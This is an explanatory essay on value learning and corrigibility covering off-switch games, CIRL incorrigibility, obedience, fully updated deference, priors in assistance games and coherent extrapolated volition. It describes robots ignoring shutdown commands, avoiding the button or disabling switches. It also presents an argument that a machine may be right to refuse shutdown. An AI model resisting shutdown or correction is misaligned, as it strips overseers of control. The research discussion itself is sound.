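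Neth grants that this is sensible if Rob's prior is sensible. But designers turned to uncertainty because they couldn't write down the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think that the right prior is any easier to write down. If deference depends on the prior, the off-switch game still requires designers to get the prior right.

Neth also questions whether real machines would value information as the theorem requires. A machine may rationally avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to worst cases, uses ranges of probabilities, or isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Designers might still want some of these features, for example to match people's own aversion to risk.

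### Robots with the wrong model

The robots so far have all had a correct reward formula and a prior that gave the truth some probability. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a case where the programmers make an error. One action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's formula has a sign error, in which case it computes $2 + 52\theta$ instead. This is above 1 for both values of $\theta$, so the faulty robot takes the action whatever the person tells it.

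If $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This combination occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying it gains nothing. Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. For example, suppose a robot had the correct formula but its prior gave $\theta = 1$ a probability of zero. It would always value the action at 2, so it would also ignore every objection.

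Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, look at orders more generally. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. If the robot's model is correct, acting on the mean of its posterior does at least as well in expectation as always obeying. It does better if the human makes mistakes, because the robot can sometimes do what the human should have ordered.

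Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose among ten actions, each with a value that depended on ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of these features obeyed less often than one with the right model, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than one with the right model, and it still did better than a robot that obeyed blindly. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

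A robot with too few features may receive orders that none of its hypotheses can explain. Suppose it has two features, and three actions score $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on them. No weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best one, so the robot has no reason to follow an order to take it. Likewise, it has no reason to follow an order to make nothing in the office-supplies game whose formula omits the cost of each item.

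The prior can produce disobedience even if the hypothesis space has no such gap. The simulated robots used no prior and took the $\theta$ that best fitted the human's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot, with a suitable limit on the size of $\theta$, follows the first order it gets whenever some $\theta$ makes that order best. A robot that acts on its posterior mean may refuse the same order, because its prior can outweigh the evidence from a single order. Misjudging how noisy the human is also changes how this supposedly optimal robot acts, but doesn't affect the robot without a prior.

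The robot can use this property to detect missing features. It always obeys the human's first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions differ too often, its features are probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

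Carey points out that the check relies on the rest of the program being correct. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and performs the bad one whenever it intends either. It will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then perform the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the prior and the reward formula are wrong. In the sign-error game, requiring the robot to obey the shutdown command restores a positive expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can give the command, it does. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't neatly solve the problem either. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when its formula is correct. If the reward exactly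 offsets what it loses by shutting down, even a trivial benefit will lead it to avoid the button.

### Priors designed for deference

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) ends by asking whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favour deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, develop the same model. A person reveals some preferences, and the robot learns a utility function from them, then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. In their example, the robot is an assistant that helps an employee of an online shop decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back.

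The robot's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its mean function gives the expected utility of each act, and its covariance function sets how closely the utilities of different acts vary together. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot always defers to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the robot defers only if it represents its own uncertainty. If it instead predicts a single utility for each act, deferring to that person only adds risk.

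Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the mean and covariance functions, so a designer has to supply them. The covariance function determines how much the robot learns about one act from preferences over others. If it makes utilities vary slowly from act to act, a few comparisons will leave the robot nearly certain about acts that nobody has compared, so it will have little reason to ask about them. A covariance function that lets utilities vary quickly keeps the robot uncertain for longer. A Gaussian process is a flexible way to express uncertainty, but how much the robot defers still depends on the designer's settings.

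Forcing people to choose can also reduce deference. Someone who can't rank two options but has to pick one may pick differently the next day. Benavoli and colleagues show that this person looks irrational to a robot that assumes a complete ranking. They propose letting people leave options unranked and giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for ignoring it. Designers who give shutdown this priority explicitly write one value into the machine, and its force no longer depends on the machine's uncertainty.

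In some games, the designers can make the prior irrelevant by changing the human model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks. One possible shape needs a block on top and a block at the side, in either order. The other needs its next block at the side. A person who wants the second shape always starts at the side, while a person who wants the first and acts as if working alone starts there half the time. Placing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the second shape. If the robot starts with more than two thirds probability on the first shape, it builds that shape whichever move the person makes, even when the person wants the second.

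Their remedy is a robot that assumes the person picks informative moves, as in the cooking game, and so takes a block at the side as a sign of the second shape. In the class of games they study, the person can then convey any goal in one move, whatever the robot believed at the start, as long as the robot considers that goal possible and each possible goal has its own move. If a person who wanted the first shape happened to start at the side, this robot would confidently build the second.

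### Fully updated deference

Now suppose the machine is very capable and has plenty of time to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that considers three utility functions possible and believes that people know which one is right and will act on it. If they reached for the off switch, the machine would have evidence that it was pursuing the wrong one.

Suppose each of the three functions has a probability of 1/3. Devoting everything to one function is worth 1 if that function is right and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 1/3 on average. Dividing the machine's efforts equally among the three is also worth 1/3. If people left to themselves would achieve 0.6 under the right function, the best of these choices is for the machine to let them switch it off.

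But the machine can also stay on, learn which function is right by watching people, and then pursue it. That is worth 1 minus the value lost in learning, so it beats shutdown if the loss is less than 0.4. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off before it has learned anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If other sources were available, a robot might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide.

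Making the uncertainty permanent would not keep the machine deferring to people. If no observation could show the machine which function is right, people's behaviour can't either, so it has no reason to leave the decision to them. It then acts on the mean of the remaining functions, as with Arbital's sealed coin toss. If the evidence does settle the question, the machine pursues whatever function its learning rule identified. In both cases the prior and the update rule determine what it pursues, and its initial uncertainty no longer gives people any control over it.

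Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people protest and try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The protests don't change its goal because its prior ruled out the possibility that people don't want paperclips.

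The difficulty also applies to correcting the prior. If the designers notice the mistake and try to install a different prior, the machine can predict that the new one would lead it to pursue something else. That would be worse by its current standards, so it has the same reason to resist the change as a machine with a fixed utility function.

### How much the objection proves

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied that the paperclip example needs a prior that gives every other goal zero probability. In the Astral Codex Ten exchange, he argued that a machine should start from a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission on the way. Even if the prior excludes the true utility function, it may include one so close that pursuing it gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably still be far more than they could achieve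 unaided.

He also applied the off-switch theorem to the extra option. "Stay on and keep observing" is itself a plan, so the machine should announce it and let people veto it unless it is sure that observing does no harm. This is a good answer for a machine with a reasonable model of people, but the theorem assumes that people use the switch only when doing so serves them. A machine that estimates how reliable people are may find that no reward in its hypothesis space explains their attempts to switch it off. It will then conclude that they act more or less at random, as it did with the person who refused to make stationery, and their vetoes will give it no reason to stop.

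A stronger reply is that the machine may be right to refuse shutdown. If the true utility function has a nonzero prior and the machine's beliefs are well calibrated, it resists only when it expects staying on to be better for people by their own standards, and on average it will be right. A machine that resists wrongly must have a bad prior, a bad model of humans or some other fault in its beliefs. On this view, the objection concerns misspecification, and making the machine uncertain about utility is no worse than other approaches that also fail if the machine's beliefs are wrong.

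The reply is right about where the fault lies, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. A machine that accepts correction only when its prior is sound provides no protection against an unsound prior. If uncertainty can't provide that protection, designers still have to specify a procedure for learning values that gives the right answer with unlimited data. Convergence theorems don't provide such a procedure, because they take the hypothesis space and the human model as given.

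Russell considers specifying such a procedure much easier than specifying the values. Similarly, someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes progress by writing an algorithm instead of guessing the digits. Yudkowsky agrees but maintains that nobody knows such a procedure yet. He expects that any procedure people can now state would leave the machine with a mean utility function far from human values once further evidence was no longer worth gathering. A correct procedure would produce a machine that does the right thing, but that machine wouldn't necessarily let its designers correct it.

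For Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Even if it could, this might not matter right away, because a machine that still has a lot to learn from people has a reason to ask them. Designers could use that period to study what it has learned and improve the prior, but they would have to do so while the machine still had little to gain from resisting the change.

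## Where priors come from and whether they are value choices

Designers of early systems mostly wrote the priors themselves. The uniform prior over feature weights in the 2016 navigation experiment is a typical example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on 500 randomly chosen reward parameters, with a program playing the human, so the prior didn't have to describe any actual group of people.

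Besides the uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and a Beta prior when a few goal states probably matter much more than the rest. They also tried a prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards, and it did better than the uninformed priors in artificial adventure games. They had generated the games themselves, so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones.

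A designer can also set a prior over rewards without writing one down. The 2016 experiment used a learning algorithm, from a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, that starts from a uniform prior over paths through the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this indirectly sets a prior over reward functions. In all these cases, the researchers set the prior without involving anyone the machine might serve.

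### Preferences left behind in a room

A robot can learn about a person's preferences from the state of her home before it has watched her do anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this evidence to infer preferences that people forget to state. In its example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which is more probable if she takes care not to break it. For each possible reward function, the robot works out how Alice might have behaved and how probable the room's present state would then be. It adds the reward it infers to the one Alice specified and acts on the sum.

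In small simulated rooms, this robot went around the vase. In an orchard where it had no instructions, it found two apples in a basket and kept picking. In another room, where one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was still running, the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the second battery. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who disliked batteries would have left the room in nearly the same state.

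The method failed when the vase was on the robot's route but not on Alice's. A careful Alice and a careless one would both have left it intact, so the robot could not infer from the unbroken vase which she was. The robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked over this one.

The robot's prior can determine whether it breaks a vase in its path. Suppose breaking the vase lowers the owner's reward by 5 if she minds and by 0 if she doesn't, while going around it lowers her reward by 1 either way. The robot should go around if the probability that she minds is above 20%. Suppose its prior is 10%, and that an owner who doesn't mind breaks the vase on half of her walks past it, while one who minds never does. Each walk that leaves the vase whole then doubles the odds that she minds. After two such walks the probability is 31%, and the robot goes around. If she never walks past, the probability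 stays at 10% and the robot breaks the vase. With a prior of 30%, it would have gone around in both cases.

The room's state comes from Alice, but Shah and colleagues supplied the features (such as the number of broken vases), a Gaussian prior over their weights, and the rules for how the room changes. They also had to specify how long Alice had been active. Overestimating that time still led to correct inferences about what to avoid, since the vase had apparently survived for longer. But it led to worse inferences about how much she wanted apples, since someone who picks only two in 100 steps can't want them much.

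What the robot knew about Alice's starting point also mattered. It broke the distant vase when it knew where she had started. When the researchers instead gave it a uniform prior over starting points, it considered walks Alice never took, including some from places where her shortest path would have broken the vase, so it correctly went around the vase. Shah and colleagues found their method fairly robust to this prior, but they caution that the result may be specific to their simple grid worlds.

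*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses learned features in place of the handwritten ones, and learned models to simulate people's actions backwards in time. The method could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The features then depend on the researchers' choice of data and training method instead of on a handwritten list.

Some preferences leave no trace of this kind. Shah and colleagues concede that their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people didn't put it there. They think this matters little for household robots but may be important for more capable systems.

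### Goals from a dataset

Laidlaw and colleagues took the goals for their block-building game from a study published in 2019, whose participants could build any house they liked in Minecraft, so no researcher had to specify which houses people are likely to want. They scaled down houses that were up to twice as large as their grid allowed, and kept separate sets of houses for training and testing.

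The assistant represents its prior with a neural network, not a list of probabilities. The network learned from the training houses to predict which type of block the finished house has in each cell, and its predictions before the human has done anything serve as the prior. It tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions.

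This prior made the assistant useful. In tests with a program that imitated human players, the assistant cut the simulated human's actions from about 200 to 158. With a program that also planned ahead and built at about the speed of real people, it cut them from about 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to copy an expert human helper saved only about 4 actions. Sixteen real people rated Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

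Every test used houses that the researchers had set aside from the dataset. In the human study, each participant was randomly assigned one of these houses, saw it as a transparent blueprint, and built it five times, including once for practice. The assistant can therefore infer a house it has never seen from the way someone builds it. The grid can also represent a bridge, but the network has been trained only on houses, so we don't know how well it would help someone who wanted to build one.

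The participants in the 2019 study shaped this prior without knowing it. Laidlaw and colleagues decided to use the participants' houses, and chose which ones to keep and how to resize them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how designers could train language-model assistants in the same way. Designers would collect a large set of descriptions of tasks people might want done. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The collection would serve as both the hypothesis space and the prior. Whoever assembled it would decide how common requests for tax advice are relative to requests for poems, and which requests never come up.

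### Priors from language models

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to supply parts of the system that designers used to write. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the language model supplies the human model. A person and a robot see a construction from different sides, and the robot has to infer the person's target. For each target in a set given in advance, the language model generates actions the person might plausibly take and compares them with what the person did.

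In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model interprets what a person says to a robot. It identifies which reward features the remark concerns and estimates how the person wants their weights to change. The choice of features determines which parts of the robot's prior can change, and the list of features is again fixed beforehand. A language model has a larger role in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), where it generates both the hypotheses about someone's preferences and the prior over them. For one study, the researchers gave every version of the system the same hypotheses to compare the results with an exact Bayesian calculation.

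*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt. It replaces the assistance game's single fixed $\theta$ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow and shrink during a conversation. Someone planning a cake starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes candidate sets of goals, including some that the person hasn't stated, and removes those that look unlikely. It then compares the remaining sets two at a time, and the system estimates each set's probability from its wins and losses.

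This removes the designers' list of goals, but the right goal may still be missing from the candidates. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. Pairwise comparison selected the right answer every time it was among the candidates, but when the language model had to generate ten candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than simpler methods. Guessing among the five choices would have scored 20%. The test is small, and quiz questions are only a stand-in for inferring wishes, but the result suggests that a goal missing from the hypothesis space is still a problem when a language model generates the hypotheses.

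A language model can also give designers different priors depending on how they query it. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison was 100% accurate, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate, or for probabilities over all of them, was 56% to 63% accurate.

The system's reward is the number of active goals it satisfies. Unless the designers add weights, avoiding dairy counts as much as buying a preferred brand, even for someone with an allergy. Ma and colleagues don't claim that their method is optimal or that it converges, but they point out that people can read the goals and the system's uncertainty about them. In their main experiments, a language model played the user from a written profile. Such tests may make a prior that also comes from a language model look better than it is, because the simulated user and the prior could reflect the same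 assumptions about what people want.

A language model can also choose actions without an explicit belief about goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses such a system as a baseline in a cooking task. The model receives the person's stated preferences and a list of valid actions, and returns one action. It uses its general knowledge of cooking to fill in whatever the person hasn't specified. It still makes assumptions about what cooks want, but it doesn't express them as probabilities that someone could inspect.

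When a prior comes from a language model, the model's developer and the assistant's designers share responsibility for it. The developer chose the training data and methods, and the designers chose the model and wrote the prompts. They may all have done this without forming a view on how likely people are to want dairy in a cake.

### From a prior to a choice of values

The argument that these choices amount to choosing values has three premises and a conclusion:

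1. Where a person's behaviour doesn't show which of several goals they have, what the machine does can depend on its prior.
2. The designers choose that prior, or choose where it comes from.
3. Nothing the machine observes can correct their choice, because its observations fit all of those goals equally well.
4. In such cases, the designers' choice works as a choice of values.

In the distant vase example, a robot with a prior of 10% breaks the vase, and one with a prior of 30% goes around it. Alice's wishes are the same in both cases, so the prior meets the rough test for a hidden value specification.

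The first premise needs the word "can" because the remaining goals sometimes recommend the same action, and many different priors lead to the same choice. A prior of 5% would also have led to breaking the vase, as 10% did. The premise also covers fewer cases than it might seem, since evidence often arrives and outweighs the prior.

The second premise is most open to doubt when the prior comes from an indirect source. Nobody on Laidlaw's team decided what the houses should look like, but the team chose the dataset, and a different one would have produced an assistant with different expectations. Designers who choose a source have less control over the result than those who write the probabilities themselves, and they may know less about what they have chosen.

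The third premise, about the machine's own observations, may be true only for a time. Alice may come home, find the pieces and complain, and the robot then has evidence that she minds. The designers can collect complaints from many homes and raise the prior that other people mind too. Their choice of prior therefore decides what happens only until evidence separates the possible goals, or indefinitely if no behaviour can separate them.

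The conclusion concerns the effect of the choice, not the intention behind it. Designers who set the prior at 10% may have no opinion about vases. Nor does this reasoning make every false belief a choice of values, because machines can discover some errors more easily than others. If a machine wrongly believes that a footbridge leads to the office, the person ends up somewhere they didn't want to go, but nobody would say that the designers chose the person's values. The machine normally discovers that error when it arrives in the wrong place. A robot that is wrong about Alice's values can break the vase, reach the purple door, and still register its plan as a success.

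### Priors as forecasts

A critic could object that a prior is just a forecast about people. Suppose the designers survey vase owners and find that 30% would mind. If the designers had written 10%, they made a factual mistake, and its size can be measured. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. A forecast of 10% for every owner has an average penalty of 0.76, while a forecast of 30% has 0.61, the lowest possible when every owner gets the same forecast.

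This objection is right about many cases. The robot had no evidence about the distant vase, but its designers could have obtained some, and they had a duty to look for it instead of choosing freely between values. Laidlaw and colleagues in effect tested their prior when they tried the assistant on houses it hadn't seen. A designer who consults good data about the right people is choosing values only in a limited sense.

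Grading a forecast does require a population, though. Suppose half the owners are older and half younger, and 25% of the older ones would mind a broken vase but only 5% of the younger ones would. A forecast of 15% for everybody is accurate on average, and a robot that uses it breaks the vases of both groups. A robot with a separate forecast for each group goes around the older owners' vases. The separate forecasts would also score better, so the critic can fairly tell the designers to use them. But the designers could keep dividing people by income, religion or other traits until they had too little data for each group. Wherever they stop, the robot treats each person as typical of a group that the designers defined.

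Even a perfectly accurate prior doesn't settle how to treat a minority. If 15% of owners mind having their vases broken and the robot can't tell them from the rest, a robot that maximises expected reward breaks their vases to save the others time. The designers decided that small savings for many people could outweigh a large loss to a few, and they chose the scale for comparing the two.

Surveys also can't test some beliefs, such as the belief that people usually pick what they like rather than what they dislike. Asking people what they prefer only helps if we already assume that they answer more or less correctly. Almost everybody makes that assumption, including the designers, but they make it because it is clearly reasonable, not because the data require it. What the machine infers about people's preferences depends on that assumption.

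### Whether every learner needs a prior

Defenders of assistance games sometimes argue that every learner needs a prior. No finite record of behaviour determines what someone will want next, so a machine can't learn this without assumptions. A hand-written reward function is a stronger assumption, since it amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on one $\theta$. If we object to designers choosing a prior, we should object more strongly to their choosing the goal itself.

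That is a good reason to prefer an assistance game to a handwritten reward function, but it doesn't make the prior neutral, because an unavoidable choice may still favour some people over others. Also, not every learner needs probabilities over goals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published in July 2026, does without them. Its game has $T$ rounds. The person has a preference $\theta^{(t)}$ in each round $t$, and the sequence of preferences can be anything, provided that it is fixed before play begins. In each round the person acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Success is measured against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that tells the person how to act on each preference and one that tells the assistant how to respond to each action. The shortfall is called regret:

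$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\bigl(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\bigr).$$

With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, the paper's algorithms keep regret growing no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and over a long game the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. This guarantee holds for every permitted sequence of preferences, including those the designers thought unusual. By contrast, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, in a paper from the same month, keep the usual assumption that both players know the initial distribution over goals.

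The regret paper drops the prior but keeps the hypothesis space. It fixes a finite set of preferences and a reward function that assigns a number to each combination of a preference and a pair of actions. The hindsight benchmark is only the best way of responding to preferences in that set. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

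The assistant also sees the reward after each round here, which is a considerable advantage over the 2016 game, where it never sees the reward. In the office-supplies game where every item secretly lowers the human's reward by 1, an assistant that saw the true reward could discover that each batch leaves the person worse off, whatever formula the designers had written. But somebody would have to build the device that reports the reward, perhaps a rating button, and the assistant would optimize whatever that device measured. The designers would no longer have to choose a prior, but they would have to choose what to measure.

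Finally, the guarantee is weak enough to allow outcomes a bad prior would produce. To someone with $\theta = 0.6$, 90 staples are worth 36 and 90 paperclips are worth 54. An assistant that made staples every day would give this person two thirds of the value of the best batch, which meets a 63% guarantee. The paper's algorithms would probably do better in such a simple game. But the paper shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general.

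### Whether a broad prior favours nobody

A broad prior helps where evidence is plentiful, because the person's behavior quickly outweighs it. Where there is no evidence, it doesn't give designers the neutrality they may hope for. As the exchange-rate example showed, a prior that is uniform in one unit is lopsided in another. Even when everyone agrees on the unit, the machine still has to act on the prior.

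If the robot in the distant vase example gives equal odds to Alice's minding and not minding, breaking the vase now has an expected loss of 2.5 and going around it has a loss of 1, so the robot goes around. This favours owners who mind over owners who would rather the robot hurried. Most people would probably accept that because a broken vase is a worse mistake than a short delay, but that is a judgement about harm. If going around had a loss of 3, the same even odds would lead the robot to break the vase.

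Standing still isn't neutral either, since it also favours the owners who mind. The robot can do better by asking Alice, which produces evidence where there was none. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar for when the reward inferred from the room conflicts with the instructions. Whether the robot asks still depends on its prior, as in the off-switch game, but if it does ask, Alice decides about her own vase.

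### Whether learning only restates the problem

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues more generally that learning under uncertainty only restates the problem of specifying a goal. The designers couldn't write down what people want, so they wrote a hypothesis space, a prior and a human model, which together determine what the machine infers people want. If they don't know how to get the goal right, it is unclear why they should know how to get these right. Neth similarly doubts whether the right prior is any easier to write down than the right reward function.

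One reply is that a restated problem may be easier than the original. Russell makes this point with his comparison to finding a square root, and the block-building assistant supports it on a small scale. Specifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely goals takes about 1,300 yes-or-no answers. The houses aren't equally likely, so the true figure is lower. But most of what distinguishes one player's house from another's has to come from the player, because the designers didn't know which house each player would receive.

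Another reply is that a machine that learns its goal can recover from some mistakes that a machine with a fixed goal would repeat. At one point, Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built the walls of a house too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. A machine with a fixed plan of the house would have put the block back. We wouldn't expect this difference if learning a goal were merely another way of specifying one. It matters in practice because designers make mistakes with either method, and only learning lets the user correct some of those mistakes by acting.

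Neither reply fully answers Ngo. The assistant could correct the height of the wall because its hypothesis space included walls of many heights and breaking a block was evidence about them. In the office-supplies game, the complaint that every item is unwelcome had no such effect because the designers' formula had no term for it. Success was also clearly defined in the block-building game because each player had a blueprint, whereas nobody has one for what a person wants from life or which of their choices were mistakes. Russell and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether anyone knows how to write the procedure for that case.

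Ngo's criticism is therefore strongest where the robot has no evidence about what Alice wants. Suppose one designer writes "ignore vases" into a reward function, and another uses a prior that gives Alice a 10% chance of minding. Both robots would run over the same distant vase, but the second would have gone around it if Alice had walked past the vase twice.

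## What the programmers choose in coherent extrapolated volition

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the programmers write the initial dynamic, the procedure that first works out what people would want. They don't write a list of possible goals or a prior over them. Yudkowsky expects the initial dynamic to consist of things like mathematical viewpoints, optimisation targets and training games for the AI, with nothing that looks like politics, such as a mention of Democrats or Republicans, or of who should rule Australia. He calls his description of the wish that the machine should compute poetic, and it is much too loose to run as a program. To turn "knew more" or "grown up farther together" into a computation, the programmers have to settle questions that the wording leaves open, and different answers can lead the machine to different results.

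### Whose minds the machine extrapolates

Yudkowsky starts from the billions of people alive today. He leaves out chimpanzees, but the extrapolated humans can admit them in a later round. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues that if it is right to care about animals, extrapolated humans will care about them, and the machine will protect them anyway. If it isn't, including animals from the start would build in a mistake. The entry adds that animals' extrapolated wishes might be horrible. For example, they might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.

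Arbital concedes that these two arguments would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build or fund the machine, since their extrapolated wishes could bring in everybody else. Its reason for starting with all living people is mostly political. Living people can object or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule that strangers might agree on. The rule excludes the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Young children and uncontacted tribes can't object either, but the entry includes them because they will live in the resulting future and because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead.

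A commenter on the entry doubts that this line is as natural as it looks. Others could argue for weighting everyone by their present influence, counting all humans who have ever lived, or giving weight to future generations. If the aim is to leave nobody a reason to fight over the machine, equal weights may be a poor choice, because they greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved. The choice of weights can easily reverse a result. If 70% of people hold 30% of the influence, a wish that only they share wins under equal weights but loses if people are weighted by influence.

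In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the starting population of CEV as a choice the proposal leaves open. He asks whether it should include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. He considers starting with living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to widen the group. He thinks the exact boundary may not matter much, because few people are close to it. That seems right for embryos, but the dead and the animals would outnumber living adults.

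The programmers also have to decide whether to combine people's extrapolated wishes or have the machine carry out each person's separately. Yudkowsky rejects starting with an individual procedure because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back, so a mistake in the individual procedure's rules for how people interact would last forever. An individual procedure would also have to follow the extrapolated wishes of a six-month-old, whose mind contains no plan to become an adult, and it might turn the infant into a "super-infant" instead of a grown human. Under a collective procedure, other people's wishes for the child would count too. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarians are right, he is wrong to start with a procedure that allows coercion, but he defends the choice as moral caution.

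### Which changes count as improvement

In another example from Yudkowsky's essay, Fred, who asked for the wrong box, plans to murder Steve. He claims that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and made up this reason afterwards. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

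If the machine gave Fred more facts and more time to think but didn't weaken his hatred, he might only come up with a better plan for acting on it. The machine weakens the hatred because Fred wishes he were free of it. If Fred were proud of hating Steve, the clause about becoming more the person he wished to be could strengthen the hatred.

The extrapolation also depends on the company a person keeps. Yudkowsky doesn't want to extrapolate who someone would become alone in a padded cell, so the machine has to model how people influence each other as they grow. It may leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. A version of Fred who spends fifty simulated years among kind friends will probably want different things from one who spends them watching such programmes.

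The machine also has to separate good arguments from manipulation. A page about extrapolated volition on the online forum LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", and warns that a pattern of rotating spirals might in effect hack a human brain. The page relies on people's own standards to tell the two apart. But someone who has fallen for a clever fallacy will usually endorse it afterwards, so the result can depend on whether the machine applies the standards they held before or after they heard the argument.

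Yudkowsky sees a similar circularity in "wiser", because the machine can't make someone wiser before it knows what they mean by wisdom. It has to give the present person more knowledge and more time to think, ask for their definition, and repeat the process with the improved person. He also rejects letting the programmers define wisdom and search for wise people to put in charge, which he calls taking over the world by proxy.

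Arbital acknowledges that even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem "complicated and value-laden". It suggests programmers might first need to build an AI that can learn what people mean by their instructions, and then tell it to carry out CEV. The programmers would then have to teach the AI what "know more" means instead of defining it in code, so the AI's interpretation would depend on how they taught it.

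### Whether an improved self is a good judge

Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea. According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for somebody is what a fully informed and rational version of them would advise them to pursue. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) applies four of Sobel's objections to extrapolating a single person's volition, which might be a necessary step in extrapolating humankind's.

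One objection is that a person's improved self would give different advice at different times, and it isn't clear which advice should count. Two others start from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The improved self would therefore have to live the lives one after another, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. The second objection is that someone who remembers every life may no longer be able to appreciate what each was like for a person who knew only that one. The third is that the process might drive the improved self insane. The fourth is that an improved self used to perfection might conclude that the original person is so limited that they would be better off dead.

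In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) examines the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which someone could compare all the lives open to them. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life normally requires already being a certain sort of person. According to Rosati, an advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the idea leads to vexing problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible.

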